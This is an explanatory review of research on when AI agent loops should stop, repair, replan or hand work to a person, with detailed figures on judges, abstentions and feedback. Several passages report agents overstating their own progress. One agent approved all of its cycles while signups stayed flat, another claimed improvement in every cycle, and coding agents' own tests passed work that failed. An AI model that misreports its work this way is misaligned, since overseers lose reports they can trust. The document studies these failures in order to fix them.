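Under VRR-Stop's rule, another small edit is worthwhile only if the program has less than an 8% chance of working. Some runs got stuck adding and removing the same change, and a few of these alternated between a working and a broken program. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep a program's logic consistent by rewriting all of it, while a small edit may require changes elsewhere.

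Later repairs sometimes undo the damage done by earlier ones. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examined repeated repairs to code that sets up servers and networks. In 28.5% of 5,968 cases, at least one check went from passing to failing and back, or the reverse. Of 2,639 checks that a repair broke in the standard setting, 36.6% passed again later, usually after the next repair. An agent that stops right after breaking a check can therefore miss a recovery that one more repair might bring, though most of the broken checks did not recover.

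More capable models also break working code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents, including one based on GPT-5.6, carried out a series of requests on the same program. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that had worked before, which accounted for 37–55% of first failures. In most of these cases, the agent broke a feature that it had added in an earlier conversation and whose tests it had never seen. These were new requests rather than repairs, and the figures are shares of failures, so they don't give a damage rate for the formula.

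### Keeping the best version

Damage is much less of a concern when the check is reliable. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran five software tools with up to ten repairs per task, using compilers and tests as the judge. A task left the loop once it passed, so no later repair could break it. The share of completed tasks kept rising, but most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs. In a simple loop for writing software tests, the first repair more than tripled the completion rate and the second nearly doubled it again, while each repair from the sixth onwards added 2% or less.

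In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) removed the risk of damage by keeping the highest-scoring program so far. Their score combined correctness, speed and memory use, all of which a computer can measure. Because a bad revision cannot lower the best score, the only reason to stop is that the next improvement is probably too small to justify another revision.

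They modelled how much a program's score tends to improve in one round and found that the gain shrinks as the score rises. The best policy is then to stop when the score reaches a threshold, which is the same in every round. On 50 programming tasks, this policy gave the best balance of score and cost for all three commercial models and all four values they assigned to quality. It outperformed every fixed number of rounds from one to six.

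The checkout agent can easily keep its old reports, but choosing the best one is difficult because no test can check whether a diagnosis is true. The agent has to rely on the judge's assessment, which may be wrong in the same way every time.

Asking the judge more often may not help much either. VRR-Stop treats the votes as independent, given whether the result is actually valid. If the judge misreads the same log line in all eight votes, they contain little more information than one vote, and the formula greatly overstates the certainty they provide.

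### Repair, replan or abandon

VRR-Stop estimates whether another repair is worthwhile, but not how much of the plan the agent should change. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models that choice mathematically for a plan that fails partway through. Here, repairing changes part of the plan, replanning replaces the whole plan, and abandoning the goal includes handing it to a person.

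Whether to stop or attempt another repair depends on the effective depth of the damage, d. This is the share of remaining steps the agent must recheck because they failed or depend on a step that failed. If each step of a ten-step plan needs the previous step's result, a failure at step 4 affects seven steps and d is 0.7. If the steps are independent, the same failure affects one step and d is 0.1.

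If one step fails at random, it affects an average of 1 + R/n steps, including itself. n is the number of steps, and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on another, directly or indirectly. A ten-step chain has 45 such pairs, so a failure affects 5.5 steps on average. Two separate five-step chains have 20 pairs in total, so a failure affects three steps on average.

Suppose writing a new ten-step plan carries a penalty of 20 units. A repair carries a penalty of 15d, plus 25d because the repaired plan is worth that much less than a new one. The total, 40d, equals the penalty for a new plan at d = 0.5. The average failure in the ten-step chain has d = 0.55, which favors a new plan, while the average of 0.3 in the two shorter chains favors repair.

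Changing a plan can also cause trouble for others. An engineer may have approved the steps, or another agent may be waiting for one of them. Tewari therefore adds a price σ for each changed step. If a repair changes a share r(d) of the steps and a new plan changes a share p, repair is better when:

repair cost + loss of quality + σ·n·r(d) < replanning cost + σ·n·p

Suppose σ is 1, a new plan changes 80% of the ten steps, and a repair changes a share of 0.4d. The total is then 28 units for the new plan and 44d for the repair, so the point above which replanning has the lower total moves to d = 0.64. The average failure in the ten-step chain falls below that point, so repair is the better choice for it. If σ is 5 or more, replanning never has the lower total.

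Abandoning the goal makes sense when neither repairing the plan nor replacing it leaves enough value. Suppose finishing the task with a new plan is worth 60 units before deductions, handing it to an engineer is worth 45, and changing steps adds no further deduction. A new plan leaves 40 units, which is less than the 45 from handing the task over, so it is never the best choice. A repair leaves 60 − 40d, where d is the depth of the damage, and this exceeds 45 only when d is below 0.375. If the damage is deeper than that, the agent should hand over the task.

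The agent may not know how deep the damage is. If d is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, a repair takes 20 units on average, the same as a new plan. An agent that checks first can repair the shallow damage in 12 units and replan after the deep damage in 20, for an average of 16. Checking therefore helps if it takes fewer than 4 units. If d could only be 0.7 or 0.9, the agent would write a new plan either way, so checking would save nothing. A judge's reason for abstaining could serve as the check when it shows which parts of the plan are still usable.

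Tewari also assumes that each repair makes a plan harder to work with, a burden the paper calls "patch debt". This debt grows until a new plan becomes the better choice. Falling prices for language models also favor making a new plan. If a new plan costs 4 units instead of 20, the agent should switch at d = 0.1 when changing steps costs nothing, or at about 0.27 when each changed step costs one unit. Agents with cheap planners would then rewrite their plans after almost every setback, unless developers made them account for the disruption to others.

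Tewari tested the mathematics with about 1.6 million numerical evaluations of the basic model and found no violations. Those calculations show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Tewari ran no trials with agents.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of revising travel plans after cancellations and closures. With one disruption, new plans kept about 65% of the original arrangements and repaired plans kept about 92%. With two or three disruptions at once, new plans kept 57% and repaired plans kept 86–87%.

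With one disruption, the best replanning system succeeded in 485 of 500 cases, and a repair program without a language model succeeded in 484. With several disruptions, the replanning system succeeded in 93% of cases and the repair program in 89%. This fits Tewari's prediction that replanning becomes more attractive as damage gets deeper. But with either of the other two language models, replanning did worse than the repair program in both tests.

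In one comparison, a language model that edited an existing trip after a single disruption changed about one item but used 17 to 24 times as many tokens as a system that wrote a new plan. The replanning system used the language model only to extract the traveller's requirements and left the planning to a conventional solver. Because the size of a change is a poor guide to the tokens it uses, a developer would need to measure both options.

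### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

A simpler rule does without error rates and stops when the agent's drafts settle down. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this with one model that wrote answers and another that criticised them. A small program turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between consecutive drafts was:

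D = 1 − cos(current embedding, previous embedding)

D is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The loop stopped once D had stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds.

On 60 HotpotQA questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six fixed rounds and scored 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.02, the margin Shrivastava had set. Stopping after three rounds used 53% fewer tokens and scored about the same, while returning the first draft used 86% fewer and scored 0.030 higher. These questions have short answers that the model could often find in one attempt, so any rule that stopped early would have done well.

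Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115. Part of that gain is probably luck, because an unreliable judge overrates some drafts, and choosing by highest score tends to select them. A version of the rule that asked the judge for a score after every round also used 129% more tokens than six fixed rounds without improving quality.

The checkout agent's four plans that reorder the same queries would probably have similar embeddings, so the rule could stop a loop that an exact comparison of the words would miss. But adding "read the slow-query log" to a long plan may also change its embedding very little, even though that step could answer the question.

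The greater danger is treating a stuck draft as a finished one. The checkout report stays the same from round to round because the agent never obtains the missing log, so its drafts would satisfy the stopping rule by the third round even though the cause is still unknown.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) measured a related risk within a single model's reasoning. The researchers sampled the model's answer at intervals as it worked and simulated stopping when three consecutive answers agreed and the model was confident. Only 50.5% of those answers were correct, compared with 90.7% when the model finished the same problems. Agreement near the end was much more reliable. When the last five answers matched, 90.4% were correct, but a program that has to decide midway whether to stop cannot detect that the model is almost finished.

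Text that has stopped changing is a better sign when the task needs no new information. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. At the most predictable setting, every abstract reached a version that the model left unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. A Gemini model judged ten of the abstracts and preferred the final version each time. The facts were already in the text, so GPT-5.5 only had to improve the wording.

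An agent that investigates a fault has to find the facts as well. If its program stops because the drafts no longer change, the program should record that as the reason and keep the judge's last verdict.

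## Does the reason for a refusal improve the next plan?

When a judge refuses to pass a report, it can return only the verdict or add a reason. Kamelhar argues that the planner needs the reason, because a planner that isn't told what was missing will probably leave it out again. The opposing view is that most of the benefit comes from a reliable gate, a check that only decides whether to keep a result. On this view, if the gate keeps good results and discards bad ones, the agent can improve by trial and error, and an explanation adds little.

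A developer who accepts Kamelhar's view would try to improve the judge's explanations, while one who accepts the other view would try to give the judge better evidence for its decisions and would not worry much about what it writes.

### What GSAR's experiments tested

Kamelhar calls passing the abstain reason to the planner "the single most effective lever" against degenerate replanning loops. The paper doesn't compare loops with and without the reason. It also doesn't report how often the judge abstained or how many replans a successful report needed. The claim may come from experience with production systems and could well be right, but the published data can't confirm it.

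The published experiments use FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that includes the Wikipedia sentences that support or refute its claims. For each claim, a program retrieved the five closest passages from a database, and a language model judged the claim against them. GSAR then computed a score and selected release, rewrite or replan.

Reports with a single claim seldom received a middling score, so Kamelhar also had a model write summaries with deliberate faults. Each contained at least one supported claim, one plausible inference without direct support and one confident overstatement. Four models judged summaries for 200 claims, and three of them went on to 1,000. Kamelhar stopped the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its run would have taken more than eight hours. These were the decisions on the 1,000 faulty summaries:

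| Judge | Release | Rewrite | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 631 | 283 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet | 213 | 369 | 418 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 117 | 455 | 428 |

The experiments only simulated what happens after these decisions, so no planner chose between tools and no specialists went back for more evidence. Kamelhar says that recoverable cases never needed more than three replans, but gives no counts. Kamelhar lists a test of the complete system, with a coordinator, specialists and a judge, as future work.

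Kamelhar reports that the option to rewrite saved between 283 and 455 replans per 1,000 summaries. These figures match the "Rewrite" column because Kamelhar calculated them by removing the option to rewrite and relabelling each of those decisions as a replan. The real saving would be smaller if some of the rewritten reports failed again and needed a replan anyway.

The scoring formula also determines the direction of two other comparisons. Setting the penalty for contradicted claims to zero removes a term from the denominator, so the score cannot fall. The score cannot rise when complementary claims are counted as ungrounded, because this removes them from the numerator. The average scores were consistent with both constraints for every judge model. The experiments do measure the size of these effects. Without the penalty, the average score rose by between 0.016 and 0.058 in the runs with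 1,000 claims.

When the experiments used GPT-5.4 and Opus as judges, GPT-5.4 released more than five times as many faulty summaries, so a planner would receive far more requests for a new plan from Opus.

The judge's classification also affects the reason it gives. With one claim per report, the four judges classed only 31–37% of the refuted claims as contradicted. For some of the others, the search may not have retrieved the refuting sentence. But if a judge reads evidence against a claim and calls the claim unsupported, its reason will lead the planner to look for more evidence when it should look for another cause.

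### A gate that returns only its verdict

The most direct evidence for the opposing view is a small experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They had seen an agent run a consumer website for six weeks. It approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

In the experiment, an agent edited a small website to increase signups. After each change, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up. The number depended on whether the page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent could not access the simulator or see these rules. Because the visitors were the same each time, chance could not turn a gain into a loss.

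The agent and its tools stayed the same throughout, but Park and Choi varied who decided whether to keep a change:

- The agent decided for itself.
- A stronger language model decided after reading the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject a change unless there was evidence for it.
- The simulator decided, and kept a change only if signups rose.

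After a rejection, the program restored the last accepted version and told the agent why the change was rejected. Each of the three arrangements had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of the changes left signups the same or lower.

The last row of the table comes from three extra runs in which the simulator returned only whether it had accepted the agent's change. In the main runs, it also returned how much signups had risen or fallen and the current total.

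| Who decided | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that did not help | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 56% | 76.7 |
| The stronger model | 9 | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator, with numbers | 8 | None, by definition | 113.0 |
| The simulator, verdict only | 9 | None, by definition | 110.0 |

All runs started from about 33 signups and gained a lot in the first cycle. When the agent judged itself, the average rose to 95.0 and then fell as the agent kept adding plausible features that made the page worse.

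The stronger model accepted nine changes, four of which reduced signups, and rejected three of the eight changes that increased them. It approved a short customer endorsement above the signup button because it judged that this added no friction, but signups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites for possibly broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where the files contained everything it needed. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected all others. The agent's own verdict was still wrong about half of the changes it accepted. The judge therefore probably struggled with the first task because nothing in the files showed how visitors would react.

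The judge had to accept or reject every change. On the first task, a judge that could abstain might have done so on most changes, as GSAR's judge should when the slow-query log is missing.

### How far the pilot bears on the dispute

The results give some support to the view that the gate matters most. The agent that received a written explanation after each rejection by the stronger model ended with fewer signups than the agent that learned only the simulator's verdict. Its proposals did not improve either. With the judge's explanations, 56% of changes failed to help, compared with 56% with the simulator's numbers and 50% with the verdict alone. A reason from a judge that lacks the evidence can also steer an agent away from good changes, as in the case of the suspected broken links.

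But the verdict-only runs removed numbers from the feedback, not reasons. "Signups fell by 6" doesn't explain why they fell, and the simulator never gave a cause in any version. The equivalent in GSAR would be withholding the score of 0.55 from the planner, which few people would expect to matter. Park and Choi did not test what happens when the planner doesn't get the sentence about the slow-query log.

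The pilot is also too small to show that the numbers made no difference. The three runs with numbers ended at 130, 117 and 92 signups, and the three without at 122, 104 and 104. The averages differ by 3, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −37 to +43. The gain over the starting point was about 80, so the numbers could have helped a lot or hurt a lot.

Trial and error also suits the website task unusually well. Nearly half of the agent's changes helped, so a gate that discards the rest soon improves the site. An investigation, however, may depend on one particular record. Suppose the checkout agent could read any of 20 further logs, only one would settle the question, and each replan adds one log at random. With a limit of three replans, the agent finds the right log 15% of the time, but if the judge named that log in its reason, the agent could read it on the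 first replan. A real planner guesses better than chance, but even a sound gate can't help it when none of its attempts is good.

### What happens when feedback says more

Experiments that change the content of the feedback give a more direct answer, although none of them involves an abstention.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested how two small models planned their moves in short text adventures. Each game had three rooms and a goal, such as finding a spoon in a chest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the program ran it from the start of the game. If a command was impossible, the model saw its failed plan with one of four kinds of feedback and tried again, up to four calls in total. The table shows how many of the 50 games each model solved.

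| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| The position and text of the failed command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands possible at that point, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Almost all of the gain came from the list of possible commands, and more attempts did not make up for leaving it out. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved 4 with the plain error message, whether it had four calls or eight. With the full feedback, it solved 11 with four calls and 12 with eight.

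The list gives a reason for the refusal, but it also shows what is in the room, and one of its entries may be the winning move. That weakens what looks like strong support for telling the planner more. In the checkout case, the closest equivalent would be a list of the logs the agent has not opened, and the program running the agent would have to add that list.

A diagnosis goes further and explains what caused the failure. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a reviewer that runs its own tests on a program, gives a verdict and describes the suspected fault. Two models then revised the same set of starting programs for contest problems, up to eight times each. On the 12 hardest problems, their best scores out of 100 were:

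| What the model saw besides its program | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| The official verdict and score | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| The reviewer's verdict and code that generates a test input | 13.4 | 35.8 |
| The reviewer's verdict and diagnosis | 20.1 | 39.1 |
| All three outputs of the reviewer | 19.3 | 38.3 |

Both models did better with the diagnosis than with the official verdict at all three levels of difficulty, by one to about four points. The comparison gives the diagnosis an advantage, because the reviewer is a capable model and its tests use extra compute. The reviewer also did part of the programmer's job, since 54% of the 163 diagnoses that correctly identified a fault also suggested a repair.

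Comparing the two kinds of reviewer feedback is fairer, since the reviewer did its work in both cases. The diagnosis beat the test-generating code in five of the six combinations of model and difficulty, and adding the code to the diagnosis brought no consistent gain. A model that receives such code still has to work out what the failing input means. Feedback about what is wrong with the work or what to do next seems to help more than extra detail about the symptoms.

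*FeedbackEval* (2025) suggests a moderate gain. Models repaired faulty code in 57.9% of cases when given test results and in 62.9% when given advice from a model that had seen the correct solution. A real judge has no such solution to consult, so its advice would probably help less.

In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a language model planned tasks for systems of several machines, and a separate tool converted each plan into working controls when it could. In one scene, GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of cases without replanning, 75% with simplified feedback and 80% with full feedback, so three quarters of the gain came from being able to replan at all. Across all scenes and models, however, simplified feedback had the second-lowest success rate of the four versions tested, so the extra detail helped.

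The feedback also has to be right. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes a component that scores a plan's steps and the links between them before a language model corrects the plan. When the researchers replaced this component with a simpler network that scored each part largely on its own, the corrected plans were worse than unchecked plans in several settings. Without a reason, a planner may search at random, but a wrong reason may lead it to change a sound part of the plan.

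Feedback can't help if the check passes faulty work. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined coding agents that run their own tests before submitting a repair. Among the cases it analysed in which the agent failed the official tests, the agent's own tests had passed at least once in 81.2% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. A better explanation would not have saved these repairs, because when the agent's tests passed, there was no failure to explain. Similarly, if the judge releases the checkout report, the planner will get no feedback about the missing log.

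One system does separate the two kinds of refusal. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) check a household robot's plans with a program that applies formal safety rules. If a plan is unsafe, the program gives the planner the chain of facts behind the ruling, such as that the pot is metal and the microwave is on. If the program lacks a fact it needs, it asks the user. In the tests, the robot took no hazardous actions and needed an average of 1.1 corrections per task. But the planner gets its explanations from rejections, and a person supplies the missing facts, so the study does not test whether a planner can resolve an abstention by itself.

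### Revising against starting afresh

Extra rounds help an agent even without feedback, because they give it more chances. A fair test therefore compares revision with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) illustrates this with Self-Refine, in which a model drafts, criticises and rewrites its answer. Three rounds take seven model calls, so they should be compared with a majority vote over seven independent answers. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion at the same number of tokens.

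In Verma's experiment, the smallest model solved 74.9% of the exercises when it received the original question again. It solved 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results, with up to eight repair attempts, and used twice as many tokens. That was still 12.2 percentage points more than it solved with no second attempt, so whether feedback appears to help this model depends on the comparison. The largest model did about equally well with either method.

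An experiment in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) comes close to the test needed to settle the dispute, because it includes a placebo. It used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-exercise pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each model then had four more attempts.

| What the model saw besides the exercise | Combinations solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
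| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and general advice in the same format | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, since facts from the failed run led to more than twice as many solutions as general advice in the same form. But the facts only offset the harm of showing the models the failed program. The models did just as well when they started afresh. İşcan also found that the advantage of facts over general advice reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not hold for other exercises.

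Verma found no such advantage for real test results over a bare notice of failure, but in both experiments the failed attempt itself did harm when the model was weak. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports the same for small tool-calling agents, which tended to repeat a call that had just failed. Most of this effect disappeared when the record showed a different call failing instead.

Arimbur compared repair with independent attempts on one of the sets of Python exercises and found that repair does relatively better as models become more capable. The comparison isn't exact, because the repairs used the model's most predictable setting, while independent attempts need some randomness to differ from one another. All of the models in these comparisons are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may make better use of the reason for a refusal and be less likely to copy a failed plan.

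A developer can combine revision and new attempts in the same task. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) lets a model revise an answer until the revisions stop changing it, then spends the rest of the budget on new attempts. The method treats an unchanged answer as a sign that more revision is pointless, without assuming that the answer is correct.

Fresh attempts are less attractive for an agent that investigates faults than for one that writes Python programs, where each attempt costs a fraction of a cent and a test can identify the one that works. In a new investigation, specialists would have to use their tools again, and no test can confirm the diagnosis. The agent would also lose the processor figures and the checkout log, which were sound. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the evidence but hide the failed plan from the planner. Nobody seems to have compared this with passing on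 the judge's reason.

### An experiment that would decide

The test needs a set of simulated faults with known causes, in which the first plan leaves out a record that would settle the question. The agent runs until the judge abstains, and the program saves its state at that point. It then continues several times from the same saved state, so that the plan, the evidence and the remaining budget are identical. Only the message to the planner differs:

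| Condition | What the planner reads in the checkout case |
|---|---|
| Reason passed | The judge abstained because the slow-query log is missing |
| Reason withheld | The judge abstained |
| Irrelevant reason | The judge abstained because the certificate renewal record is missing |

The irrelevant reason should come from an unrelated incident and be about as long as the true one. In *Feedback That Backfires*, the substitute failure shared most of its words with the real one, which made the comparison harder to interpret. An irrelevant reason might also send the planner to a useless log, so the experiment also needs a version with no reason. If the true reason beats the irrelevant one but does no better than giving no reason, passing it on has no practical value.

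A fourth condition could test the fresh start by hiding both the failed plan and the reason while keeping the evidence. Each condition should have the same limit on total tokens and tool calls, including the judge's.

The experiment should first record whether the next plan requests the missing log, which ordinary code can check. It should also record whether the final diagnosis matches the known cause and how many replans it took. GSAR's own score would be a poor measure, since leaving the diagnosis out of a report can raise it.

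Some of the faults should be ones that no existing record can settle. In those cases, a good reason for a refusal should lead the agent to stop or narrow its conclusion. The experiment would show whether the reason instead leads the planner to search for a log that doesn't exist.

If the researchers find no benefit from passing the reason, the planner may be ignoring good reasons or the judge may be writing bad ones. To tell which, the researchers could repeat the "reason passed" condition with reasons written by an engineer who knows the cause of the fault. If the planner does well with the engineer's reasons and badly with the judge's, the judge needs improvement.

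The experiment could be fairly small. Suppose the planner requests the missing log in 20% of cases when the abstention comes without a reason and in 40% when it comes with one. About 80 abstentions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the work would go into building the simulated faults.

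## What an abstention can tell a planner

An abstention can help a planner choose its next step even without a stated reason, but only if the judge abstains more often in some situations than in others and those situations call for different responses. If a judge abstained on one report in five regardless of what was wrong, the planner would learn nothing from an abstention. Rejections were similarly uninformative in the pilot by Afoud and Wu, because the judge rejected every plan.

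The idea of letting a machine abstain comes from character recognition. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should leave a character unidentified, which is now known as the reject option. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and an abstention a penalty of 2, the machine should answer only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right. Researchers now call this selective prediction. *SCOPE* (2026) applies it to language-model judges that compare two answers. It sets a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give below a chosen limit, provided that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

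Selective prediction protects people who rely on the judge's verdicts, and a person can handle the cases the judge declines. A planner has to act on those cases itself, so it needs to know what they have in common.

### Three situations, three verdicts

Suppose a report can be in one of three situations. It may be valid. It may be fixable, meaning that the agent has the evidence for a correct report but wrote a faulty one. Or it may be undecidable on the evidence, like the checkout report without the slow-query log. The agent should release a valid report, rewrite a fixable one and change its plan for an undecidable one. These rates are invented for illustration:

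| Situation | Share of reports | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Judge abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Fixable | 50% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Undecidable | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Out of 1,000 reports, the judge abstains on 185, of which 15 are valid, 50 are fixable and 120 are undecidable. A report it abstains on therefore has a 65% chance of being undecidable. By the same calculation, a report it rejects has an 80% chance of being fixable.

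| What the planner receives | Valid | Fixable | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 7% | 80% | 14% |
| Abstention | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| "Not passed", covering both | 7% | 64% | 29% |

If the program merges the two signals, "fixable" is always the best guess, and the agent never changes its plan for an undecidable report. It responds correctly to 655 of the 1,000 reports, compared with 725 when the signals are separate. Merging the signals makes the agent rewrite the 50 fixable reports on which the judge abstained, but it no longer changes its plan for the 120 undecidable ones.

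How much an abstention shifts the odds depends on the ratio between two abstention rates:

odds of undecidable to fixable, after = odds before × (abstention rate if undecidable ÷ abstention rate if fixable)

The odds that a report is undecidable rather than fixable start at 2 to 5. An abstention raises them to 12 to 5, because the judge abstains six times as often on undecidable reports as on fixable ones. The starting odds matter as much as the judge does. If the agents collected evidence so well that only 5% of reports were undecidable and 65% were fixable, a report on which the same judge abstained would more likely be fixable than undecidable.

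*VeriCUA* (2026), which checks the work of agents that operate computers, abstains when its evidence doesn't settle a task, but its two-valued scoring counts the abstention as a failure. A benchmark that needs a simple pass rate may have to do this, but a planner would be unable to tell an abstention from a failure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also records a requirement as "unmet" if its budget runs out before it can decide whether the agent met it, but it adds a marker for missing evidence. A planner can use the marker to tell the two cases apart, even if other software reads only the two-valued verdict.

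### Software faults recorded as abstentions

A judge can also fail to give a verdict because of a software fault. Suppose 20% of the judge's replies are unreadable, regardless of the report, and the program records each as an abstention. The planner now receives 348 abstentions from 1,000 reports, and 200 of them are software faults.

| What the planner receives | Valid | Fixable | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
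| Abstention, with no faults | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| Abstention, with 20% faults | 21% | 40% | 39% |

An abstention now makes "fixable" slightly more likely than "undecidable", so it is no longer a good reason to change the plan. The two are equally likely when about 19% of replies are unreadable. If 2% were unreadable, an abstention would still make "undecidable" 60% likely.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. A version that searched once and then judged the evidence failed on five claims (about 2%) because a reply had the wrong format or a component didn't finish. A version that broke each claim into dependent questions failed this way on 58 claims (20%). The researchers recorded these failures separately from abstentions.

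GSAR counts a judge's reply as an abstention when it can't be read. Kamelhar's implementation first tries to read the reply in the required format, then tries to extract the fields by other means. If both attempts fail, it fills in a score of 0.5, empty claim lists and the status "abstain". This safely prevents the release of an unchecked report, but it is a poor way to choose the next step, because the agent then gathers more evidence though nobody has found a gap in it. The default values also don't include a reason for abstaining.

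Calling the judge again would take far less compute than a new investigation. If the fault persists, the agent uses up both replans and marks the report as degraded, even though the first report may have been correct. And if the judge failed because the evidence was too long, gathering more could make another failure more likely.

### Faults that look like verdicts

A broken judge can instead produce what looks like an ordinary verdict. In four runs of the tests on 1,000 claims, a change in the login state cut off access to the judge models, and the software switched to a simple fixed-rule judge without a warning. Kamelhar says the results would have looked just like agreement between different models. The fault was discovered because the claims contained a phrase that the fixed rules always insert, and supposedly different judges had sorted the claims in exactly the same way.

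Those runs contained no abstentions, so a planner checking for them would have detected nothing. Kamelhar's published code now blocks summaries of results that share such a pattern, and the paper recommends an alarm when the share of fallback verdicts rises suddenly. Labelling every verdict with the name of the judge that produced it would let the planner's own program detect the switch on the first report.

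### Does a low score carry information?

GSAR also replans on a low score, so the score has to meet the same test as an abstention. It should be lower for worse reports. To check this, Kamelhar had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 100 items that GPT-5.4 had judged, made up of 50 single-claim results and 50 deliberately flawed summaries. The comparison used a rank correlation, which is +1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

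| Material | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval | Agreement on whether to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | +0.53 | +0.34 to +0.70 | 100% |
| Flawed summaries | −0.24 | −0.49 to +0.02 | 48% |

The result for single claims is encouraging but probably too favourable, because Opus saw GSAR's classification of each claim when grading it. When Kamelhar changed the grader's instructions to reflect the view of an engineer in production, the correlation fell to +0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

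For the flawed summaries, the interval just reaches zero, so the score may have no relation to quality. Opus graded 49 of the 50 summaries 3 or lower out of 5, which left few differences to rank. Kamelhar also found that GPT-5.4 often counted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that contained invented claims. No person graded any of the material. Still, the flawed summaries are much closer to an agent's report than single claims are, and the results do not show that a planner could use low scores to identify the worse summaries.

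### Four codes for an abstention

GSAR's judge can write its reason for abstaining as free text, which a planner can read but an ordinary program can't easily act on. If the judge also returned a reason code from a short list, the program could choose a response before calling the planner.

| Code | What has happened | In the checkout case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A record that would settle the question exists, but the judge doesn't have it | No step collected the slow-query log | Add a step that collects it |
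| Ill-posed question | No record within reach can settle the question | The database never kept a slow-query log | Ask a narrower question or hand over to the engineer |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records disagree | The slow query ends five minutes before the first request has to wait | Compare the clocks of the two machines |
| Judge failure | The judge's reply was missing or unreadable | The judge's reply breaks off halfway | Call the judge again, or call another judge, and leave the plan alone |

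The judge cannot set all of these codes alone. If it crashes, the surrounding program has to record the failure. The program also has to correct a code when a tool call shows that the judge chose the wrong one. For example, if the planner requests the slow-query log and the database has none, the program should change the code from "missing evidence" to "ill-posed question".

Conflicting evidence needs its own code because collecting more records of the same kind may only add to the disagreement. Such conflicts are also a common cause of abstention in CoreSec, the network-fault diagnosis system. The fact-checker built by Pavlíček and colleagues has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, but FEVER has no matching label, so the researchers count that verdict as "not enough information" on FEVER claims. That makes sense for scoring, but a planner that received the converted verdict would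 search for missing evidence when the problem is that the existing evidence conflicts.

A judge can give the wrong reason for abstaining when one of its internal steps fails. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* uses one model call to check each piece of evidence against its source, and it discards the piece if the program cannot parse the reply. If that piece was a requirement's only support, the judge could mark the requirement as lacking evidence when the cause was a formatting error. Each component therefore has to report its own failures, or the final abstention code will be wrong.

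An abstention can also show which stage failed. The full design that Afoud and Wu propose has separate checks for individual steps, how the steps fit together and the final answer. An agent that repairs software might stop and report that its second edit failed the step check because the change could not be applied, and keep the edits that had already passed. The pilot tested only part of this design.

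### How well judges find faults

These codes help only if the judge notices a problem. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so by inserting one known fault into each copy of research agents' work. They altered a reasoning step in 140 cases, a tool call or the handling of its result in 132, and a passage of the final report in 200. A judge scored the original and the altered copy separately and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

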